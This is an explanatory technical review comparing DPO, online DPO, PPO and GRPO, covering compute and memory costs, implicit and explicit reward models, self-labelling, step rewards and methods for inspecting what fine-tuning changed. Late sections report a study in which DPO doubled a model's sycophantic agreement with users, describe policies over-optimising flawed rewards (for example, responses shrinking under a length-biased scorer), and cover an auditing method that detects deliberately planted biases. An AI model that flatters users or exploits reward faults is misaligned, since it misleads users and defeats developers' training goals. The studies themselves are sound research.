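Online DPO beat ordinary DPO on every task, although both used the same loss and the same human-style labels. It also beat PPO, which used the same reward model and also trained on fresh responses. The advantage of using an explicit reward model therefore doesn't have to come from PPO's update rule. However, the tasks are artificial and the models had at most 1.3 billion parameters. PPO is also sensitive to tuning, so its scores here may understate how well it can perform.

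The reward model in this experiment stayed fixed while the policy changed. On several tasks, its accuracy on the policy's latest responses fell sharply, at times to about 50%, no better than guessing. D2PO addresses this by collecting new preference labels during training for a small number of the policy's current responses. It retrains the reward model on these labels, then uses it to label many more responses. Singhal and colleagues collected 1,000 to 4,000 new labels and used the reward model to produce between 16,000 and 64,000 more. On three of the four tasks, this made better use of a limited number of labels than training the policy on those labels alone.

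In a more realistic test with Llama 2 7B and UltraFeedback prompts, D2PO also achieved higher reward with 500 new labels, but its AlpacaEval results did not consistently improve.

### Whether the labeller has to be explicit

D2PO can use any model as its labeller, so Singhal and colleagues replaced the explicit reward model with a separate model trained by DPO on the same preference labels. The two worked about equally well. When the policy instead labelled its own responses using its implicit reward, training failed to converge on two tasks and went poorly on a third, but this version did best on the fourth. Singhal and colleagues think the policy's mistaken labels fed back into its later labelling. A separate implicit model avoids this because it learns only from the original source of preferences.

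In Lin and colleagues' iterative-DPO test, by contrast, the explicit labeller improved the policy much more than the implicit one did. This could be because Lin and colleagues trained their labellers once and then applied them to a changing policy. That created a response shift, under which implicit models rank less accurately than explicit ones. In D2PO, both labellers kept training on the policy's current responses, and the two kinds of model are usually about equally accurate on data similar to their training data. If this is right, the form of the reward matters most when developers don't collect new preferences as the policy changes.

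Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiments fit this account, since labels from a fixed explicit reward model improved policies already trained with DPO. They did not test labels from a fixed implicit reward model on the same responses, so their result does not separate the effect of the labeller from that of fresh sampling.

### Extra prompts

Extra unlabelled prompts explain little of the performance gap between PPO and DPO. PPO did worse than DPO in the 2023 summarisation tests even though it had extra prompts, and it did better in Ivison and colleagues' tests without any.

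Ivison and colleagues also trained on such prompts, taken from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on that benchmark rose from 46% to 62%, compared with 58% when the same reward model was used with general UltraFeedback prompts. But weaker reward models had difficulty scoring answers to unfamiliar prompts, and adding mathematics and coding prompts to the general set slightly lowered the average score across all benchmarks. For Llama 3 8B, the average fell from 65.8 to 58.9. Extra prompts help when they resemble the intended task and the reward model can score the answers well, and online DPO can use them in the same way.

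### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons often use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead of PPO. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the others', so it doesn't need the separate network that PPO trains to predict rewards.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) compares GRPO with DPO on tasks with and without answers that a program can check. Online DPO performed about as well as GRPO, and both did much better than offline DPO. A semi-online version, in which the model generating the responses was updated less often, came close to the fully online methods. This is the most direct evidence that DPO's main weakness is its fixed data, because the DPO loss performed well when the responses were newly generated.

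This may also explain Xu and colleagues' programming results. Their iterative DPO made the models worse even though its labels, which came from test cases, were accurate. This is possibly because it trained on batches of older responses, mixed with solutions from the dataset that the policy might never have written. Iterative DPO may need fresh data more often than they provided it.

Offline DPO's disadvantage may also depend on model size. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports that a version of GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 percentage points at 1.5 billion parameters, and that the ranking of methods changes with scale. Earlier results were mixed. Tang and colleagues found that the gap between offline and online training narrowed slowly as policies grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, while Xu and colleagues found that PPO helped the largest models most in programming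 tests. Changing the DPO loss seems to help little. The 2026 study tested 20 variants under identical conditions, and none reliably outperformed the original.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found limits to using fresh responses in iterative DPO for mathematical reasoning, where developers commonly sample many solutions to each problem and use a checker to find correct ones. Sampling more solutions brought diminishing returns and made it more likely that a faulty solution would pass the checker and become a chosen response. The paper's alternative method, PACE, matched or beat iterative DPO with 16 samples per problem while using about a fifth of the computing. PACE also held up better when the researchers deliberately corrupted 20% of the labels, whereas the methods that sampled heavily learned more from the errors.

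## What does skipping the reward model save, and what is given up?

DPO saves compute by leaving out reinforcement learning. Skipping the reward model would save nothing by itself, since training one takes about a quarter less compute than running DPO on the same preference pairs. Developers give up a scorer that they could reuse, combine with others and test before training a policy on it. The implicit reward can do some of these jobs, but it usually takes more compute per score.

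### Memory during training

PPO usually uses four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model, which predicts the final reward from each point in a response. DPO uses only the policy and the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the reasons for DPO's lower training cost.

The number of models is only a rough guide to memory, because a model in training takes up far more than a frozen one. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, count 16 bytes per parameter for a model in training and 2 for a frozen one. The 16 bytes cover the weights, a more precise copy of them, the gradients, and two running averages that the usual training algorithm, Adam, keeps for each weight. Applied to models of equal size, their figures give these totals:

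| Training stage | Models in training | Frozen models | Bytes per parameter | Total at 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | Reward model | None | 16 | 128 GB |
| PPO | Policy, value model | Reference model, reward model | 36 | 288 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference model, reward model | 20 | 160 GB |
| GRPO with a program as checker and no KL penalty | Policy | None | 16 | 128 GB |
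| DPO | Policy | Reference model | 18 | 144 GB |
| DPO with stored reference log-probabilities | Policy | None | 16 | 128 GB |

The totals leave out the intermediate results of each computation, which can need as much memory again when responses are long.

The last row is possible because the reference model and the responses stay fixed. A developer can run the reference model over the dataset once, store one number per response and then remove the model from memory. For 270,000 pairs, the stored numbers take up about 2 megabytes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this method as a way to save memory in DPO. Online DPO cannot use it, because its responses are generated during training.

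DPO needs half as much memory as PPO but saves little compared with newer methods. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), GRPO frees close to half of a run's memory by removing the value model. The table gives a similar reduction, from 36 bytes per parameter to 20. If a program checks the answers and there is no KL penalty, GRPO needs no more memory for its models than DPO does.

Developers can also reduce PPO's memory use with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, estimated that ordinary PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model would take 220 GB per GPU, and measured 68 GB with LoRA. Switching off the added weights turns the policy back into the reference model, so one copy can serve as both. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes a similar arrangement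 in which all four PPO models share one base model, at 7 and 29 billion parameters. DPO can also get its reference model by switching off the added weights.

### Operations per token

Running a model with N parameters over a text takes about 2N arithmetic operations per token, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. A training step takes about 6N per token, because computing the gradients takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. These counts exclude the extra operations that attention requires on long texts.

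Training an explicit reward model therefore takes 6N FLOPs per token of preference data. DPO takes 8N, of which 6N is for training the policy and 2N is for running the reference model. Storing the reference log-probabilities doesn't reduce this in a single pass through the data, but over three passes it lowers the total from 24N to 20N because the reference model runs only once.

PPO adds the following for every token that the policy writes:

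- 2N to write it
- 8N for forward passes through the reference, reward and value models, and through the policy to record its probabilities before the update
- 12N to update the policy and the value model

The total is 22N, assuming one update per response. Li and colleagues count 16N after generation, because their version of PPO has neither a reward model nor a KL penalty.

Suppose a developer has 270,000 preference pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model and responses of 500 tokens. Ignoring the prompts, DPO takes 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training a reward model takes 1.3 × 10¹⁹, and PPO with one new response per prompt takes another 2.4 × 10¹⁹. Full RLHF therefore needs about twice as many operations as DPO, and can need many times more if PPO samples several responses to each prompt.

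### What developers have measured

Counting operations understates the cost of writing text. Li and colleagues timed PPO on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with eight A100 GPUs, processing about 3.9 million tokens per step:

| Part of the step | Operations per token | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the responses | 2N | 181 s |
| Forward pass through the policy | 2N | 43 s |
| Forward pass through the value model | 2N | 38 s |
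| Updating the policy | 6N | 160 s |
| Updating the value model | 6N | 151 s |

Generating the responses took over four times as long as processing them with the same model, although both need about 2N operations per token. A model can process the tokens of a finished text in parallel but must generate new ones one at a time. The updates took about four times as long as the forward passes, rather than the three times expected from the operation counts. Repeating the forward pass during the update, a common way to save memory, would raise an update to 8N operations per token and explain the difference.

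At these speeds, DPO would need about 203 seconds to run one policy update and one reference pass on the same number of tokens. PPO with a reward model and a KL penalty would need about 663 seconds, a little over three times as long.

The gap widens as responses get longer. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models, describes reinforcement learning on responses that averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The developers estimate that they used about 5 times as much computing to generate text as to train on it for the 32-billion-parameter model, and about 14 times for the 7-billion-parameter one. Training time also depends heavily on engineering. An early run of the smaller model took about 15 days, and the team later repeated it in 6 with better software.

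*Tulu 3* (2024), from the same institute, reports that DPO took 10 hours on 8 H100 GPUs for an 8-billion-parameter model and 19 hours on 64 for a 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model therefore took 1,216 GPU-hours, about 15 times the smaller model's 80. It had 8.75 times as many parameters and 1.23 times as many preference pairs, which would account for a factor of about 11. Coordinating 64 GPUs may account for the rest.

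These times don't include creating the preference pairs. For *Tulu 3*, several models generated responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o rated four of the responses on four qualities. DPO still needs generated text, but developers can generate it before training and reuse the same responses in every later run. Online DPO loses this saving because it generates new responses during training.

### The price of a score

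Unlike training, scoring takes more computation with an implicit reward model than with an explicit one. An implicit score requires forward passes through both the policy and the reference model, or 4N operations per token, where N is the size of each model. An explicit score takes 2M, where M is the size of the reward model and can be much smaller than N. If Ouyang and colleagues had scored responses with a 175-billion-parameter policy and its reference model, they would have needed 58 times as many operations per token as with their 6-billion-parameter reward model.

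Picking the best of several responses shows what this means in use. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model writes 16 responses of 500 tokens each. Writing them takes 1.28 × 10¹⁴ operations. The cost of choosing the best depends on the scorer:

| Scorer | Extra weights in memory | Operations to score 16 responses | Relative to writing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, 1 billion parameters | 2 GB | 0.16 × 10¹⁴ | 0.125 |
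| Explicit, 8 billion | 16 GB | 1.28 × 10¹⁴ | 1 |
| Implicit, 8 billion, where the writer is the policy | 16 GB | 1.28 × 10¹⁴ | 1 |
| Implicit, 8 billion, separate from the writer | 32 GB | 2.56 × 10¹⁴ | 2 |

In the third row, the policy has already computed its log-probabilities while generating the responses, so only the reference model has to process the responses again. The saved log-probabilities may be slightly off, though. The Olmo 3 developers had to correct for differences between the values from their text-generation software and those from their training software.

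Models read text faster than they write it, so the delay is smaller than the operation counts suggest. At the speeds Li and colleagues report, an explicit reward model of the same size would add a little over a fifth to the writing time, and a separate implicit model would add nearly half.

A developer could also train a small policy with DPO just to score the responses of a larger one. Each score would take twice as much computation as one from an explicit model of the same size. But developers usually use an implicit reward because the policy and its reference model already exist, which saves them from training a scorer. In the 8-billion-parameter example, training an explicit model took 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Using that model instead of a separate implicit one saves 1.28 × 10¹⁴ operations on each best-of-16 choice, so the savings equal the computation spent on training after about 100,000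 prompts.

Both implicit and explicit reward models can score responses from other policies. Implicit models tend to rank unfamiliar wording less accurately, and Malik and colleagues found that explicit models also do badly as PPO rewards when they come from a different base model than the policy. Reusing a reward model with another policy therefore has drawbacks beyond the compute it takes.

### Changing β and combining rewards

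With an explicit reward model, a developer can change the strength of the KL penalty and rerun reinforcement learning without the preference data. In DPO, the penalty strength β is part of the loss, so the direct way to change it is to train on the preference pairs again. In the example above, another DPO run still takes fewer operations than another PPO run, so the explicit reward model removes the need for the preference data but doesn't save computation.

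The implicit reward also offers a shortcut. If DPO has trained a policy π at one value of β, the best policy for the same reward at a new value β′ is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × ( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )^(β / β′).

The three responses A, B and C from the derivation of DPO have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. Halving β squares the ratio of each response's policy probability to its reference probability. Multiplying the squared ratios by the reference probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to one gives 0.037, 0.163 and 0.801, which is exactly the optimal policy at β = 0.5.

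For real text, the rescaling would again require summing over every possible response. A developer can instead apply the formula one token at a time, but this is only approximate because it ignores how the new β changes the value of what could come later in the response. It also requires running both models for every token.

A developer can add an implicit reward for helpfulness to one for safety with any weights, because each reward's unknown offset is the same for every response to a prompt and cancels when those responses are compared. For the same reason, the developer can add an implicit reward to the result of a program's tests. A rule with a fixed threshold, such as applying the safety reward only when it falls below zero, doesn't work because the zero point differs from prompt to prompt.

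To optimise such a combination fully, however, the developer needs either reinforcement learning or new labelled pairs, and either one brings back most of the work that DPO avoided.

### Ensembles and unlabelled prompts

Developers can combine several reward models, explicit or implicit, by averaging their scores or taking the lowest. If five DPO policies share a reference model, scoring a token takes 12N operations, where N is the number of parameters in each model, compared with 10N for five explicit models of the same size. The implicit ensemble therefore needs 20% more compute, whereas a single implicit model needs twice as much as a single explicit one.

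Averaging scores across several implicit reward models preserves the reward margins. Taking the lowest score requires a correction first, because each model has its own offset for each prompt. The developer can subtract each model's average score over the candidate responses to that prompt. Explicit reward models may need the same correction.

An ensemble cannot remove a mistake that all its members make. If Razin and colleagues are right that implicit reward models depend on wording, five of them trained on the same pairs may all misjudge the same paraphrase. The ensemble also produces a score rather than a policy, so using it to improve a model takes another round of training.

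RLHF can also learn from unlabelled prompts, which ordinary DPO cannot. An implicit reward can supply the missing labels, but experiments by Lin and colleagues and by Singhal and colleagues had mixed results.

The Olmo 3 developers avoided labelling by having Qwen3 32B write the chosen response and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B write the rejected one for each of 200,000 prompts. They call this delta learning, because the policy learns from the difference in quality between the two responses. It needs neither a reward model nor a judge, but it assumes that the larger model's response is better in the ways that matter.

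### Testing the reward before training on it

A developer can test an explicit reward model and fix any faults before a policy learns from it. DPO trains the reward and the policy in the same run, so the developer can test the reward only after the policy has changed.

Li and colleagues' experiments show how useful this can be. They froze the value model from a PPO run on mathematics and used its score for a finished response as the reward in further training. Correct responses scored higher than incorrect ones about 96% of the time, but among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones scored lower. When they trained with the uncorrected score, the policy's responses became 35% shorter within 87 steps, and its accuracy on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition fell from 21.2% to 17.1%.

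Because the scorer was a separate model, the researchers could correct its scores without retraining it. They subtracted the effect of length and replaced the score with a pass or fail. Three runs then continued for more than 300 steps without the same drift. The scorer had been trained on checked answers rather than preference pairs, but the procedure would suit any explicit reward.

High accuracy did not reveal the fault, so a separate reward model helps only if developers test it for the right faults. Since DPO takes comparatively little compute, training a policy and testing it directly may be just as informative.

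*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate at which the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model agreed with users in order to please them (sycophantic agreement) more than doubled after DPO. The increase persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed. Training only on pairs judged by GPT led to a lower rate than training only on delta-learning pairs. An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs might have revealed the preference for sycophancy in advance, if someone had tested it on sycophantic answers. Developers can get a similar warning from DPO by training a small policy first.

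### What recent open recipes use

*Tulu 3* fine-tuned its models on example responses, then used DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards from programs that check answers. It chose DPO over PPO for DPO's "relative simplicity and speed", which mattered because it used DPO to compare many mixtures of preference data. It also trained an explicit reward model to compare PPO with DPO, but trained it only once and did not tune it.

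Their DPO loss divides each log ratio by the length of the response, to reduce the bias towards long answers. The implicit reward then becomes

(β / |y|) × log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ),

with β = 5. For a 500-token response, this is the same as multiplying the ordinary log ratio by 0.01. Anyone who uses these policies as implicit reward models should apply the same correction, because the unnormalised reward can rank responses of different lengths in another order.

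OLMo 2, an earlier model family from the same institute, has the same three training stages. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reruns the OLMo 2 recipe with answer checkers for mathematics and instruction following, and a KL penalty in the last stage.

*Olmo 3* keeps the order of stages but widens the last one to include general chat. Programs check answers in mathematics, code and instruction following, and Qwen3 32B, prompted to act as a judge, scores chat responses from 0 to 1. These rewards are explicit, but none comes from a reward model trained on preference pairs. This stage also has no KL penalty, so it uses no reference model.

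The Olmo 3 developers give two reasons for keeping DPO. First, it improved a model that could no longer learn by imitation. Training an early 7-billion-parameter version to copy Qwen3 32B's responses lowered its average on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on pairs containing those responses raised it to 72.9. Second, DPO gave reinforcement learning a better starting point. The average was 71.9 when reinforcement learning directly followed fine-tuning and 74.1 with DPO in between, though each figure comes from a single run. The developers did not train an explicit reward model on the same pairs, so the results support adding a DPO stage but do not show that an implicit reward is better than an explicit one.

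Some open recipes omit at least one of the three stages. According to *Olmo 3*, the SmolLM developers used fine-tuning and DPO without reinforcement learning, and most other recent efforts to build open reasoning models have left out preference training.

Xiao and colleagues recommend DPO when computing power is limited and preferences are clear, and RLHF for open-ended tasks and complex reasoning. The Allen Institute's recipes depart from this by using DPO for both reasoning and chat. They then apply reinforcement learning, with checkers and a general-purpose judge instead of the trained reward model used in RLHF.

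## What can the implicit reward be used for after training?

A developer who keeps the reference model after DPO can also use the implicit reward to score text. Researchers have used these scores to label new training data, reward individual steps of a solution, choose preference pairs and find out what training changed. Several of these uses need a score for part of a response, which the implicit reward provides without extra labels.

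### A score for every token

The implicit reward has one term for each token of the response:

r̂(x, y) = Σ_t β log( π(y_t | x, y before t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y before t) )

Each term shows how much more or less probable training has made one token in its context. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, explain when a term also measures how good the token is. They treat each token as a separate decision. If people judge only whole responses, the value of a partial response is

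V = β log( average of exp( reward / β ) ),

where the average runs over the ways in which the reference model might complete it. Before the first token, V equals β log Z(x), the offset from the derivation of DPO. The value of a finished response is its reward. For an optimal policy, each token's term equals V after the token minus V before it, a difference that reinforcement learning researchers call the token's advantage.

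Suppose a model has to work out 2 + 3 × 4. The reference model starts with "12" half the time, correctly multiplying first, and with "5" otherwise. After "12 + 2 =", it writes "14" 80% of the time and "15" 20% of the time. After "5", it always continues "× 4 = 20". A correct response has a reward of 2, a wrong one has a reward of 0, and β is 1. If "+ 2" and "× 4" count as single tokens, the optimal policy gives these scores:

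| Response | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 2 = 14 | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| 12 + 2 = 15 | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | −1.81 | −1.27 |
| 5 × 4 = 20 | −1.27 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.27 |

V is 1.27 at the start and 1.81 after "12", so "12" scores 0.54. The two wrong responses have the same total score, but their token scores show that the mistake is at the last token in one and at the first token in the other. After "5", the remaining tokens score 0 because the answer can no longer be right.

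This interpretation assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model applied to the sum of each response's token rewards, that both responses in a pair are complete and answer the same prompt, and that training reaches the optimal policy. Under the first two assumptions, Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent the preferences produced by any set of token rewards. DPO doesn't recover the token rewards, because shifting reward between earlier and later tokens can leave the preferences and the optimal policy unchanged.

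With limited data, the token scores can also be wrong even when the totals fit. If labellers compare only "12 + 2 = 14" with "5 × 4 = 20", the loss just requires their totals to differ by 2. A policy could satisfy this by starting with "12" 98.3% of the time and then writing "14" only 10% of the time, which would give the correct "14" a score of −2.08.

The evidence from real text is encouraging but thin. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the offer from $38,000 to $250,000 and the position from entry level to management. The token scores of a DPO-trained Pythia 2.8B model identified both errors and changed little elsewhere. The researchers hand-picked this example and call for larger studies.

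The same paper shows that searching for the response with the highest token rewards, less the KL penalty, is equivalent to searching for the most probable response under the optimal policy. Beam search approximates this search by extending several partial responses at once and keeping the most probable. Keeping five partial responses raised the win rate of summaries by 10 to 15%, but keeping more made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate. The researchers interpret this as over-optimisation of the implicit reward.

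### Familiar and unfamiliar text

Implicit rewards rank responses less accurately when the text differs from the training data, so the source of the text matters in every use:

| Use | Text that receives a score | How close it is to the scorer's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Self-labelling | New responses from the policy | Close at first, but further away as the policy changes |
| Step rewards from a fixed scorer | Solutions from other models or a changing policy | Close in subject, though the wording may differ |
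| Step rewards from a scorer in training | The policy's current solutions | Close, because the scorer keeps learning from them |
| Selecting preference pairs | Existing responses | Depends on the dataset |
| Matching implicit to explicit rewards | The policy's current responses | Close for the implicit reward, but not always for the explicit one |
| Inspecting what training changed | Single words or ordinary web text | Often far away |

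Distance matters least for inspection, where researchers want to know what the model has learned and don't need its scores to be correct.

### Self-labelling

A policy can use its implicit reward to rank its own new responses and then train on the ranking. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a form of iterative DPO called DICE. The implicit reward determines the chosen and rejected responses, and the policy from the previous round becomes the new reference model. The starting models were versions of Llama 3 8B and Zephyr 7B already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback.

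This adds no information about what people prefer in the idealised case where the new labels exactly follow the preference probabilities that the implicit reward predicts. One round then multiplies each response's probability by π / π_ref again, before rescaling, which has the same effect as halving β.

Self-labelling with the implicit reward helps if the first DPO run stopped too early and its reward was mostly right, but it also strengthens mistakes. If the first run wrongly doubled one response's probability relative to another's, one round of self-labelling raises the factor to 4, and a second raises it to 8.

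Treating the implicit reward's preferences as real labels can magnify mistakes faster because it discards the size of the margin. A margin of 0.04 predicts that people prefer a response 51% of the time, but the new pair records that response as the winner. From the second round on, the scorer consists of the latest policy and the one before it, so its scores reflect the previous round's training, including any wrong labels. Training on similar responses doesn't make the scorer accurate if it labelled those responses itself.

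Chen and colleagues add two safeguards. First, they subtract a length penalty from each implicit reward. Without it, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, although the original UltraFeedback pairs had almost no length bias. They search for the penalty that brings this average difference closest to zero, which reduced the difference to −21 characters. Second, they mix some of the original preference pairs into every round, so part of the training signal still comes from outside the policy.

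DICE raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 9.35 points for the Llama model and 8.02 for Zephyr. According to the paper, it was competitive with explicit reward models trained on the same initial data. Lin and colleagues gained only 1 point from implicit labels, but they used a smaller model and kept the scorer fixed. Singhal and colleagues found that self-labelling failed on most of their artificial tasks. The method can work, but it seems to depend on the starting policy and on safeguards against known biases.

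### Step-by-step rewards for reasoning

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Training one normally requires a label for every step. Math-Shepherd estimates these labels automatically by sampling continuations from each step and checking how many reach the right answer. At eight per step, a ten-step solution needs 80 continuations.

In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) trained an implicit reward model only on whether final answers were right, then used its token scores to judge the steps in a solution. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. Collecting the data and training the model took up to 38.8 times fewer operations than for Math-Shepherd.

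They justify the step scores with a proof that the sum of the scores up to any point is an exponential average of the total implicit reward over the reference model's possible completions. In the arithmetic example, the sum after "12" is 0.54, which lies between the plain average of the possible totals, 0.33, and the highest total, 0.73. But the result holds for any pair of language models, however badly trained, so it shows only that the step scores are consistent with the score for the whole solution, not that either is correct.

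To test the scores, the researchers had three language models write 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They rated each solution by its lowest-scoring step and picked the best. These are the average accuracies over all nine combinations:

| Scorer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (a single solution) | 39.1% |
| Implicit, DPO loss | 50.4% |
| RLHFlow process reward models | 49.1% |
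| Implicit, cross-entropy loss | 48.4% |
| Math-Shepherd, retrained on the same data | 47.8% |
| EurusRM-7B, an explicit model that scores whole responses | 46.9% |
| Implicit, KTO loss | 45.7% |

The RLHFlow and EurusRM models had different training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of an implicit reward. The comparison with Math-Shepherd is fairer, and the DPO version led it by 2.6 points. Training the DPO version further on Math-Shepherd's step labels didn't improve it, though those labels are noisy.

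The cross-entropy version doesn't need pairs. It treats σ(r̂) as the predicted probability that a solution is correct, and it still worked with only one labelled solution per problem. However, the reward's zero point now matters, because it corresponds to a predicted probability of 50%. The policy's probabilities must add up to one, so the implicit rewards for a problem can never all be positive. Even if the reference model always solves a problem, an exact implicit reward model cannot give every solution a predicted probability above 50%.

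The models that scored well also became worse at writing solutions. The DPO version solved 25.8% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 45.2% for the original Llama model. Of the four losses tested, only KTO improved on the original model, at 46.6%, but it produced the worst scorer. Developers who use these models for step rewards therefore need a separate policy to write the solutions.

### Updating the scorer during reinforcement learning

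*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) uses implicit step rewards to train a policy. In its method, PRIME, the policy writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and the implicit reward model scores every token. PRIME uses both the token scores and the results of the check to update the policy, and also trains the reward model on the new solutions and their results.

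The token scores give the policy more specific feedback than a reward based only on the final result. For "12 + 2 = 15", the result-based reward penalises every token, while the ideal implicit reward penalises only "15".

Like D2PO, PRIME keeps training the scorer to limit the response shift caused by the changing policy. Keeping an ordinary process reward model up to date would require new step labels throughout training. According to *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, methods that estimate those labels need about 10 times as many sampled solutions for each step. PRIME needs only the final results, which the program already provides.

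Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base, PRIME improved average scores on reasoning benchmarks by 15.1% over the supervised fine-tuned model. The final model also beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks with 10% as much training data. These results also reflect reinforcement learning on checked answers, so they don't show how much the implicit step rewards contributed.

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) limits the shift differently, by keeping each new policy close to the previous one, whose responses trained the scorer. Small errors can still add up over a long solution. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PURE, which counts only the lowest step reward instead of the sum, so a policy gains less from a few overrated steps.

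PRIME works only when outcomes are either right or wrong. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the idea to agents, which take a series of actions to complete a task. Its method scores whole actions instead of tokens and uses the policy from before the latest update as the reference model. It learns from pairs of attempts at the same task, which only requires judging which attempt in each pair was better.

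### Choosing preference pairs

The implicit reward can also help developers decide which existing pairs to train on. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) use a DPO-trained policy and its reference model to score the responses in each pair. They subtract the rejected response's reward from the chosen one's and train another model on the pairs with the smallest differences.

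They tested the method on four preference datasets, for training both explicit reward models and DPO policies. With 10% of the pairs, it beat five other selection methods and did better than training on the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases. Keeping 10% to 15% of the pairs worked best.

Qi and colleagues argue that a model learns more from pairs with small margins because they produce larger updates. In the DPO gradient, the weight on a pair is 0.05 at a margin of 3 and 0.5 at a margin of 0. But these margins come from the model that scores the pairs. A new DPO policy starts with a margin of 0 on every pair, so its first updates give all pairs the same weight. Pairs that are difficult for one model may also be difficult for another, but that is an empirical claim that the gradient argument doesn't prove.

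Negative margins, where the scorer rates the rejected response higher, are also a problem. At a margin of −3, the weight rises to 0.95. The paper dismisses these cases as undesirable in its argument, but its method ranks them first because it uses the signed difference. Some will usefully correct the scorer's mistakes, but others will be labelling errors, which the method would concentrate in the smaller dataset.

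A small positive margin may also mean that the two responses are nearly the same. Razin and colleagues found that pairs whose responses a model represents similarly cause the most likelihood displacement, and they filtered such pairs out. One selection rule could therefore keep a pair that the other removes. In the reported results, keeping pairs with small margins works better on average, but a developer could reduce both risks by checking the pairs with the most negative margins by hand and removing near-duplicates.

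### Matching implicit and explicit rewards

Fisch and colleagues trained a policy to match an explicit reward model's margins. *GIFT* applies a related idea without needing pairs of responses. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of new responses, 16 in the main experiments. A reward model or an answer checker scores each response, and the log ratio between the policy and the reference model gives its implicit reward. GIFT standardises each set of scores within the group by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and trains the policy to reduce the squared difference between the two sets.

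Subtracting the mean removes the offset β log Z(x), and dividing by the standard deviation removes β. The paper proves that the loss reaches zero only at a policy that is optimal for the explicit reward at some value of β, which can differ between prompts:

β(x) = standard deviation of the explicit rewards / standard deviation of the log ratios

The formula describes the final policy but doesn't determine which policy that is. With true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, the optimal policies at β = 1 and β = 0.5 both have a loss of zero, although one gives A a probability of 17.9% and the other 3.7%. The developer no longer has to choose β, but also no longer controls how far the policy moves from the reference model, which depends on the course of training.

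GIFT did better than GRPO in most of the paper's tests. With Qwen2.5 models trained on a learned reward, GIFT's length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate was 48.8% against GRPO's 35.3% at 7 billion parameters, and 61.4% against 53.1% at 32 billion. Its responses were much longer, averaging 4,291 tokens against GRPO's 2,203 at 7 billion parameters. The method uses the sum of the token scores, which favours long responses, although the researchers penalised length in the explicit reward. On Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark that corrects for style, GIFT led at 32 billion parameters but scored slightly lower than GRPO at 7 billion. The researchers warn that several differences on other benchmarks are within the noise of a single run.

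GIFT fits the implicit reward on the policy's current responses, so a shift in those responses is mainly a problem for the explicit reward, unless an answer checker provides that reward.

### Inspecting what training rewarded

The log ratio can also reveal changes that ordinary tests miss. *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) averages it over verified correct answers in each family of tasks to measure how much training has raised the probability of those answers. This only covers behaviour for which the developer already has a correct answer.

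Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for changes caused by fine-tuning without knowing in advance what they are. They run a fine-tuned model and its base model over ordinary web text and subtract the base model's token scores before the softmax (logits) from the fine-tuned model's. They note the tokens whose scores rose most at each position, then count which of these tokens appear most often across the text. Within one context, these differences rank tokens in the same order as the implicit reward, because converting the scores to log-probabilities shifts every difference by the same amount.

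A model trained on false claims about baking, for example, may raise the score of "cake" even in unrelated text. The method found more relevant tokens than an earlier one that compares the models' internal activations, even when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as text on the hidden topic. In models with deliberately added biases, it found words related to about a third of the biases in a single pass. Finding a bias that appears only in some contexts may require text that triggers it. An auditor also still has to work out what behaviour lies behind the words.

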